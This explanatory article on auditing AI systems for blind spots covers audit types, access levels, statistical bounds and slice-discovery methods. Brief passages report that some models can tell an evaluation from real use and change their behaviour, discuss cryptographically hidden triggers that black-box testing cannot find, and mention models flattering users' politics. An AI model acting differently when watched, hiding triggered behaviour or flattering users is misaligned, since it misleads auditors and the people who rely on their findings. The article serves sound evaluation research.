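# Auditing AI systems for blind spots before deployment

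## Blind spots and audits: the basic ideas

Companies and public agencies usually test an AI system before they use it, and the result is often an average, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly. A system with a good average can still fail repeatedly on one type of input, or for one group of people, that its makers never thought to check. This unnoticed failure is called a blind spot. Auditors try to find blind spots before deployment, while the makers can still change the system.

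For example, Google's image-recognition service, Cloud Vision, locates objects in photographs. On a standard test collection, its average precision for stop signs and bicycles was between 0.7 and 0.8. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports objects that are absent. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), sixteen people with some graduate training in the field looked for failures in rounds of 15 to 20 minutes. They found that the service missed stop signs partly covered by snow. A photograph counted as a failure only if the service found none of the stop signs in it.

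This kind of fault barely changes the average score because the hard cases are rare. If one test photograph in two hundred shows a snowy sign, a detector that misses every snowy sign loses half a percentage point overall. Developers usually can't look up the score for snow either, because most test collections, as Gao and colleagues point out, lack the labels needed to group the errors.

A blind spot belongs to a particular model and the data behind it, so an auditor cannot rely only on a list of conditions that were hard for another system. Snow, for example, affects some detectors much more than others. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, added artificial snow to Belgian road videos and ran the two best entries from a detection contest on them. Recall, the share of real signs that a detector finds, fell from 0.29 to 0.04 for one entry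 and from 0.07 to 0.06 for the other, which had found few signs even without the snow. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a newer system that missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. About four-fifths of its test recordings are of clear weather, so the snow figure rests on much less data, but it is enough to show that the failure is avoidable.

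### Two senses of "blind spot"

In the technical literature, a blind spot is a group of inputs. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of images that share something a person can recognise, and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. A slice is any subset of the test data that a person can describe by such a shared feature. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is worse at recognising tennis rackets when there are no people in the picture. The description matters because a developer can act on it. A developer who learns that accuracy is 35% on rackets without people can collect such photographs, but would have little to go on after learning only that it is 30% on twenty assorted images.

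"Blind spot" can also refer to a development team's own oversights. On its site for the AI Blindspot cards, a discussion aid for these teams, the MIT Media Lab uses the term for "oversights in a team's workflow" that lead to unintended harm. For example, a team may choose the wrong optimization criterion, the quantity the system is trained to maximise. Or it may leave race out of a lending model but overlook that postcode carries much of the same information, so the model can still discriminate by proxy.

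Often the oversight causes the model to fail on a group of inputs, as when a detector fails in winter because nobody asked whether the training photographs included winter. But an oversight can also exist when the model performs well on every slice of the test data. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict next year's bills, assuming that sicker people have higher bills. The model may predict bills accurately for every group and still miss patients who are ill but go untreated, because their bills are low. Searching the test data for prediction errors won't reveal this mistake, because the test data also record bills rather than illness. Someone has to question the choice to predict bills, which is why auditing for blind spots should include checklists and talks with affected people as well as search algorithms.

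### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated questions or standards, ending in a report to someone who can act on it. In *AI auditing*, a review of 341 academic papers, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) also require independence, meaning that the auditors work separately from the team that engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be specific, such as a product or a dataset, and the review excludes studies that measure fairness or safety in the abstract, with no link to anyone's accountability.

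Auditors can divide the work into four stages. For a car's sign detector, they would first decide what harm to look for and who would suffer it, such as people at a junction where the car misses a stop sign. Next they would set a standard, perhaps that the detector may miss no more than one sign in a hundred in any weather. Then they would measure the detector against that standard. Last, they would report the result to the engineers, the company's lawyers, a regulator or the public.

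A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. It is useful for comparing models, but it provides only part of the measurement an audit needs. It doesn't set a standard for a particular use, and nobody has to respond to the result. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats test results as one type of evidence that an auditor weighs against a stated claim, alongside logs, data, documentation and development records. Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a model will perform in use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran three leading models on the source videos for a benchmark of still road-sign images. On the continuous footage, the models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on a standard measure of detection. Signs in moving video blur, pass quickly and look small for most of the time they are in view.

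Monitoring after release runs continuously and tracks what happens to real users, while an audit reaches a conclusion on a certain date. Some researchers want audits to work more like monitoring. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that, for as long as a system is in use, auditors keep estimating the risk that it breaches set limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies with the most capable systems, recommends that audit findings lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. Under either proposal, a system would still need to be examined before release, when there are no users to monitor.

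Calling something an audit guarantees little. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, warns of "audit washing", in which a badly designed audit gives a system credibility it does not deserve.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Writers on auditing classify auditors by their tie to the developer, but they use conflicting labels. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention, in which a first-party audit is a company's check on its own product. A second-party audit is done by a contractual partner, such as a public agency buying the system, or by someone the partner hires. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Birhane and colleagues, however, call any auditor with a contract "internal". A consultancy that a developer pays to examine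 its product can therefore be a third party under the first scheme and an internal auditor under the second. It is clearer to use "internal auditors" for the developer's employees, "hired outside auditors" for outsiders who work for it under contract, and "independent auditors" for those who have no contract with it, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups.

Auditors who are closer to the developer tend to have more access but less credibility. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says internal auditors should expect unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard their audits as credible or independent. Raji and colleagues give several reasons for this distrust, including Google's dismissal of researchers on its own AI team who had criticised large language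 models. They also note that a company attends first to its customers. A developer of policing software, for example, will think of the police who use it before the residents they police. When a company hires outside auditors, it may control what they can publish. Independent auditors can publish freely, but Birhane and colleagues describe them as short of information and exposed to retaliation from the companies they study.

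What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access as follows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets and hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Better-aimed attacks |
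| White-box | Inspect or alter the model's internal workings | Stronger attacks, study of mechanisms, further training that exposes dormant abilities |
| Documents and data ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, choosing better tests |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can patch those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

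*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because queries reveal behaviour only on the inputs an auditor sends. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a large expert review. In the case of the snowy stop signs, the testers needed only black-box access to find the fault, but they would have needed to see the training photographs to learn why it arose.

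### Data, model and setting

Auditors can examine different parts of the same product. A data audit of the sign detector would count the winter photographs in its training set, and a model audit would measure how many snowy signs it misses. An audit of the system in its setting would check what the car does after a miss, and whether a stored map or an attentive driver makes up for it. Some audits of the setting don't measure the model at all. Birhane and colleagues cite one in which researchers held workshops with front-line staff and families affected by child-welfare algorithms.

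The setting is harder to define for general-purpose language models, because the same model may write hospital admission notes in one place and staff reviews in another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends examining one use at a time, starting with the highest-stakes use, and asking who could be harmed and how. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes separate audits of the model, each application built on it, and the developer's procedures (a governance audit). Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to assume that a clean result for one part applies to the rest.

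### Before and after deployment

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that external auditors usually examine a system after release, when it has already harmed its users. They propose auditing it internally during development, when the company can still redesign or abandon it.

Repairs are also easier before deployment. Once a system is in use, Vadlamani and colleagues note, engineers have to correct it while it is running, with no time to retrain it in full. Before release, a small fix may be enough. Gao and colleagues gave an image classifier further training on 600 photographs from groups where testers had found it weak. Its accuracy on new photographs from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 88.4%. They worked with only six kinds of household object, and a sign detector would need more labelling, since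 someone must mark where each sign is. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in much larger systems before release, and that the developers then addressed them. Early repairs spare people harm whether or not they are easier, but the claim that they are easier rests here more on reasoning than on comparison, since neither example measures how much work the same repair would have taken after release.

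Audits before deployment are limited because the real users and settings are not there yet. A car's detector that passes its audit in Spain may not be exposed to a Norwegian winter until the car is sold in Norway. People also change how they act in response to a system, or use it in ways nobody planned; Vadlamani and colleagues mention Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot. Developers change systems too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarizes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current evaluation methods often fail to predict real-world performance.

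### Kinds of evidence on whether audits work

Mathematical theory sets limits on what a given number of tests can prove, under assumptions that a real system may not meet. In planted-flaw experiments, researchers build a fault into a model and count how often a method finds it. Plumb and colleagues did this by mislabelling chosen groups of training images, so they knew which fault a method should find, but the fault was artificial. Some developers forecast before release how often a model will misbehave and check the forecast against later use. Case reports describe real audits, but the audited organisation often wrote them, and they rarely include a comparison. User studies, such as the one Gao and colleagues ran with 40 people, show what testers can find with a given tool in a short session. Interviews record what auditors believe about their own work, and public records can show whether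 anyone acted on a finding.

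## What a limited number of tests can prove

Suppose an auditor shows a sign detector 300 photographs and it finds the sign in every one. The detector may still be faulty, since a detector that misses the sign in 1 photograph out of 1,000 will usually get through 300 without a mistake. But the auditor can calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

If the detector fails on a share p of all photographs, it passes a randomly chosen one with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

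(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At that rate, a clean run would have about a 5% chance of occurring, and at any higher rate it would be rarer still. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%.

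Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formula to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests with no failures. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that, and if a model refused them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%.

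### Small groups and rare harms

The bound applies to the average over all the photographs. If 1% of them show snow, the auditor's 300 will include about three snowy ones, and for n = 3 the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate in snow. A clean result that limits the overall failure rate to 1% is therefore also consistent with a detector that misses more than half of all snowy signs. Lowering the bound for snow to 1% takes 299 snowy photographs, or about 30,000 photographs picked at random. An auditor who suspects snow is a problem can collect those 299 directly, but a large random test set can still miss blind spots that the auditor hasn't thought to test for.

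The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rewording one question 300 times is closer to running one test than 300. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a test once and fail it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers sent each test prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 20 times with varied random settings, and a larger model judged the answers. A single run agreed with the majority verdict of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and agreement rose to 95% with three runs.

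When some tests fail, auditors can use the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson, which generalises the same reasoning. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the harm is rare, the sample will often contain no failures, and the lower bound is then zero. Auditors therefore can't use a test run without failures to tell whether a model never fails or only rarely does.

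Developers often want to show that a new model has halved the rate of some harm, which takes more tests the rarer the harm is. Kaur calculates that if the old rate was 1%, 458 clean tests, meaning tests in which the harm never occurs, multiply the odds in favour of the halved rate by ten. If the old rate was 0.1%, 520 clean tests multiply them by only 1.3. If it was below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and worst harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and find other evidence.

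One alternative is a more discriminating test. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds of safety by nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure gives no information, so a high attack success rate is a poor guide to the quality of a test. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign.

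The auditor must also decide what to presume. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one claim until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, weak evidence will not change that, so a developer benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes a failure rate of 1% or more, the developer needs 299 tests without a failure to reject that presumption. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify the presumption, which is a serious gap because a test can only reject its starting claim, not confirm it.

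### Searching many groups

An auditor who doesn't know which group a model handles poorly can compare many groups, and slice discovery methods automate the search. But the more groups the auditor compares, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. Suppose a model performs equally well on every group, and the auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The largest of the 20 measured gaps will also tend to be bigger than the true gap, because the auditor picked it for its size.

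*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a safeguard called JANUS. The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as "the question is long", and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, the auditor computes each property's gap, which is the error rate on questions that have the property minus the error rate on the rest.

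To learn how large a gap chance alone can produce, the auditor shuffles a property's yes/no labels among the questions and computes the gap again. The shuffled property, called a decoy, covers as many questions as the real one but has no connection with the errors. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R of the real ones and D of the decoys have gaps at least as large as some cut-off. Since a share D/K of the decoys passed by luck, about L × D/K of the real properties would be expected to do the same. Dividing by the number that did pass gives

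estimated share of false discoveries = (L/K) × D / max(1, R)

where the "max" only prevents division by zero. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, for instance, a cut-off that six properties and four decoys reach gives (10/200) × 4/6, or about 3%. The auditor chooses the lowest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. Each property that passes then goes to the holdout set, where both groups must have enough questions and the gap must point the same way and be at least 10 percentage points.

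Repantis and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with 160 questions designed to be hard in a known way. Each question asked for a renewal code stored in linked tables. Sometimes one table linked a project directly to its code, and sometimes the model had to follow a longer chain from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five were versions of the higher error rate on long chains, and the sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in their tables.

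The researchers also tried JANUS on samples from two public benchmarks, where nobody knew the right answer, and confirmed nothing. A slice discovery method run on the same results returned groups with high error rates, up to 93% on one benchmark. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, one property had a gap of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set. A drop like this would be expected if the search had picked a property whose gap was unusually large in the discovery set by chance.

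An audit that confirms no weak groups is only weak evidence that the model has none, because JANUS misses most real patterns at these sample sizes. In simulations matching the 160-question audit, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 10 points only 3.3% of the time. The gap had to reach 36 or 37 points before JANUS confirmed it in about 80% of runs. Much of this weakness comes from the small sample. Even with a group named in advance, the auditor would need nearly 400 questions in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 40% and 50%. The holdout rule also sets a 10-point minimum, which a true gap of exactly 10 points would miss about half the time even with unlimited data.

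Standard statistical methods did at least as well as JANUS. A permutation test gives each property a p-value, which is how often shuffling would produce a gap as large as the real one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 10% divided by L, and keeps every property up to that point. With the same holdout check, it confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and likewise found nothing on the benchmarks. It also gave fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed something in 8.5% of runs on one benchmark, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg, though more decoys narrowed the difference. An auditor has little reason to prefer JANUS to the older method, but either is much safer than reporting the largest gap from a search.

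A holdout set is reliable only while it stays unseen. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing data from one audit to the next invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. Even with fresh data for each audit, false alarms accumulate over a series of audits.

### Stopping early

Many auditors do not choose all their tests in advance. They try a few cases, follow up whatever looks suspicious and stop when they are convinced, often after 10 to 50 cases. This saves expensive labelling, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. An auditor who checks the p-value after every case and keeps testing will eventually see it fall below 5%, even when nothing is wrong with the system.

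In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The audit tests the claim that the model reaches some standard, such as 85% accuracy, in every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1, chooses a group where the model looks weak, draws a random case from it and bets that the model does worse in that group than claimed.

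The odds are fair if the claim is true. Suppose the auditor bets that accuracy in the group is only 50%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. If accuracy is 85%, the stake stays at 1 on average. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

This is why the auditor may stop at any time. If the claim is true, the bets have no expected profit, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always quit at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average. An auditor who announces a failure when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however many times they looked at the results or switched groups along the way.

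According to the abstract, the method can reach a conclusion "sometimes with as few as 20 observations". That figure depends on a large fault and an auditor who knows where to look. The fastest results, 15 to 25 cases, came from an "oracle" auditor whom the researchers had told which group was weak. The researchers had also simulated the faults. In the most severe version, accuracy on chemistry questions fell to between 25% and 40%, well below the required 85%.

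Smaller faults take many more cases to detect. If an auditor already knows the weak group and bets on its exact accuracy, the stake reaches 20 after about 9 cases when that accuracy is 50%, about 42 when it is 70%, and about 330 when it is 80%. An auditor who still has to find the group will need more. The claim doesn't cover groups below 5% of inputs, so a detector that failed only in the snowy 1% of photographs could satisfy it.

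Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real system, which extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement without seeing the category labels.

An auditor can stop testing early only to announce a failure. To declare a pass, the auditor has to reject the claim that their search will find a weak group within a set budget of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the budget runs out, because until then an auditor who is about to find a fault on the next case has the same record as one who never will.

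A pass applies only to the search that produced it. In simulations, auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed models that had a built-in fault, because they rarely looked where the fault was. A pass would certify the whole model only if the auditor's strategy were certain to eventually find any group on which the model performs poorly, and only as the testing budget grew without limit. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of sampling them from real use, the result describes the auditor's mix of cases, which may differ from users' mix.

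### How much outputs can show

All these calculations need only inputs and outputs, so an auditor with black-box access can carry them out. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (an earlier version of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*), Cen and Alur compare such an audit to crash-testing a car. White-box access is like being able to inspect every part of the car too, but they consider the crash test "often sufficient". An auditor can run the same test on competing products or on a rebuilt product, and can test situations that have not yet come up. Training data are a less direct guide to behaviour, because developers can train very different models on the same data.

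A test is informative if the tester chooses the right conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many tests are needed when conditions are chosen at random, using the example of a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in testing. If snow appears in a share ε of test drives, the tester needs about 3/ε drives for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. If it appears in one drive in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 drives, yet a customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip.

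Suppose two cars behave identically except in snow, where one is safe and the other always fails. In 1,000 random drives, the tester has less than a 10% chance of seeing any snow. Srivastava's theorem implies that if the tester is equally likely to have either car, any estimate of that customer's risk will be off by at least 23 percentage points on average.

The result is sound, but it depends on the tester not knowing where the car will be used, since a tester who knew would drive it in snow. Srivastava's stronger result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can use queries to find a trigger that someone has hidden cryptographically, however the tester chooses them. Srivastava also shows that a tester who can detect the trigger inside the model can estimate the risk accurately. But the proof also lets this tester sample from real use, which the black-box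 tester isn't allowed to do, so it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helps by itself.

Casper and colleagues make the more general point that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The zero-failure bound fits this, since it holds only if the tests resemble real use. They argue that white-box access offers another kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries may turn up examples, but with white-box access the auditor can also check whether the user's politics can be recovered from the model's internal activity. If they can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt to them than finding no examples through queries. This is still not proof, because the tools for reading internal activity are imperfect, and Casper and colleagues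 acknowledge that thoroughly analyzing large models remains an unsolved problem.

Documents can expose a questionable design choice before anyone has measured its effects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who read the ranking formula before then could have asked about the weighting.

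Cen and Alur reply to Casper and colleagues that a model affects people through its outputs. A developer can train a model on flawless data and still get one that treats applicants unfairly, and the unfairness shows only when someone runs the model. New York's hiring rules, for example, concern differences in selection rates, which an auditor can estimate from the software's decisions on a representative set of applicants. Cen and Alur accept that a rejected applicant who wants to know why will need more than the outputs.

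The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are asking different questions. Black-box access is enough to measure the failure rate in a group that the auditor can name and sample, but not to show that a rare, unforeseen failure is absent. White-box access can't yet show that either, but it gives auditors another way to search, and researchers have measured how much it helps in experiments on hidden behaviour in language models.

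### Failures that the measurements hide

An auditor's bound covers only the failures that the scoring records. If a grader detects half of the failures, 300 clean results put the bound on the true rate at 2% instead of 1%. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for the extreme case, in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Sometimes a measurement that would reveal the fault exists, but nobody has switched it on. In other cases, no available signal could reveal it.

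Bajaj's most concrete example is an error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. Under one setting, the code used an average over a whole passage where it should have used a separate value for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. This distorted training, yet the usual measure of training error fell, the reward scores rose and the test results looked plausible. An auditor with only the model's scores would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

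To see how common such failures are after release, Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. The count excludes another 14 cases, which were invented composites.

The 53% is a rough figure for one collection of 36 incidents. Even if they were a random sample of all incidents, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 70%. The sample is not random, since mostly severe failures reach the courts and regulators. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents. A second engineer classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed every time, but did not check the labels for which failures were silent.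 Five of the 36 were failures of the evaluation itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without them, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj suspects that the sample contains too few evaluation failures, because they set off no alarm and harmed users can seldom trace the harm to a faulty test.

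## Experiments on finding groups where a model fails

If an auditor already suspects that a model works badly for certain groups, they can label the test data by group and count the errors in each. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It was the first study of such software to report errors for combinations of skin type and gender, such as darker-skinned women, as well as for each trait separately.

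Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one existing collection of faces and 7.4% in another. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, which the researchers split into a lighter and a darker half. They avoided racial categories, which differ between countries and cover many skin tones. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the software.

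The table shows the share of faces that each program got wrong in the spring of 2017.

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

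Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those errors were on women. It made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group. An auditor who looked only at skin type might have concluded that it had trouble with dark skin in general.

Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as roughly 10%. Skin colour itself may not be the cause, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of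 presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

### Searching for groups nobody has named

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which traits to compare, but auditors often don't. For example, some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that these models often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. An auditor can't look up the error rate for these patients if the records that come with the X-rays don't mention drains.

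Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups where a model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues developed Domino, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced another method in *The Spotlight*, and Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot. All three start with test examples whose correct answers are known.

The first step is to turn each example into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar vectors. Spotlight and PlaneSpot take the vector from the last hidden layer of the model being tested, which requires access to that model's internal workings. Domino takes it from a separate model, so an auditor can use it with only black-box access to the model being tested. For photographs, the separate model is usually CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog".

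The second, optional step is to shorten the vectors, because clusters are generally easier to find in fewer dimensions. Domino cuts them to 128 numbers and PlaneSpot to two, while Spotlight leaves them at full length.

Next, the method looks for clusters of similar examples on which the model does badly. Spotlight places a centre μ among the vectors and gives each example i, with vector x_i, a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

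k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

The number τ controls how narrow the spotlight is. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average of the model's errors as large as possible. The weights must add up to at least a set amount, typically 2% of the examples for images and 5% for other data. Without this rule, the spotlight could shrink onto the single worst error. To find another group, Spotlight discounts the errors it has already covered and searches again.

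d'Eon and colleagues tried this on a model that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight fell on reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative because it had learned only from English. Reading the worst individual errors would not have revealed this, since those were almost all reviews with the wrong label, such as a scathing review recorded as four or five stars.

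Domino assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups. If z is the example's vector, y its correct label and ŷ the model's prediction, Domino scores the example as

Σ_j P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where the sum runs over the groups j. It adjusts the groups to make the scores of all the examples, multiplied together, as high as possible. With γ at zero, Domino would group examples only by similarity. A larger γ favours groups whose members share the same kind of mistake, such as healthy lungs that the model labels as collapsed.

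PlaneSpot works on one class at a time, such as all photographs that contain a train. It describes each photograph by three numbers: the two from the shortened vector and the model's confidence that the photograph belongs to the class. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the photographs.

PlaneSpot then ranks the groups by multiplying each group's error rate by its number of errors. A group of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and a group of 10 images with 8 errors scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. This puts common problems ahead of small groups with higher error rates.

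The last step is to describe what the images in a group have in common. Spotlight and PlaneSpot leave this to a person, but Domino can suggest a phrase. It averages the vectors of the images in the group, subtracts the average vector for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches the result. For a group of snowy stop signs, subtracting the average stop sign vector should leave a vector close to the one for "snow".

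### Testing the searches on known blind spots

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers need models whose weak groups they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the weak group was rare in the training data, in others it had many wrong labels, and in the rest the model had learned a misleading association, like the one with chest drains. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault.

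Domino was worse at finding misleading associations in photographs than a much simpler method that sorted images by their correct label and the model's answer. Sorting works well for this type of fault because, if a model has learned to associate birds with sky, many of the pictures it wrongly labels "bird" will show empty sky. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known faults.

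Plumb and colleagues developed more demanding measures. Let B be a true blind spot and G a group that the method returns, and let |G| stand for the number of images in G. The first measure is the share of the returned group that lies inside the blind spot:

blind spot precision = |G ∩ B| / |G|

If this share reaches a threshold λp, the group "belongs to" the blind spot. The second measure is the share of the blind spot that the groups belonging to it cover between them:

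blind spot recall = |(all groups that belong to B) ∩ B| / |B|

Combining the groups is fair because a user who sees both "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. If recall reaches a second threshold, λr, the method has found the blind spot. Two further measures then describe the whole search:

discovery rate = true blind spots found / all true blind spots

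false discovery rate = returned groups that belong to no true blind spot / all returned groups

Suppose a model has one blind spot of 30 images, and a method returns two groups. The first has 20 images, 18 of them in the blind spot, so its precision is 0.9. The second has 25 images, 10 of them in the blind spot, so its precision is 0.4. With the precision and recall thresholds both at 0.8, only the first group belongs to the blind spot. It covers 18 of the 30 images, a recall of 0.6, so the method has not found the blind spot and the discovery rate is 0. With both thresholds at 0.5, the second group still doesn't belong, but a recall of 0.6 is enough, so the discovery rate rises to 1. The false discovery rate is 1/2.

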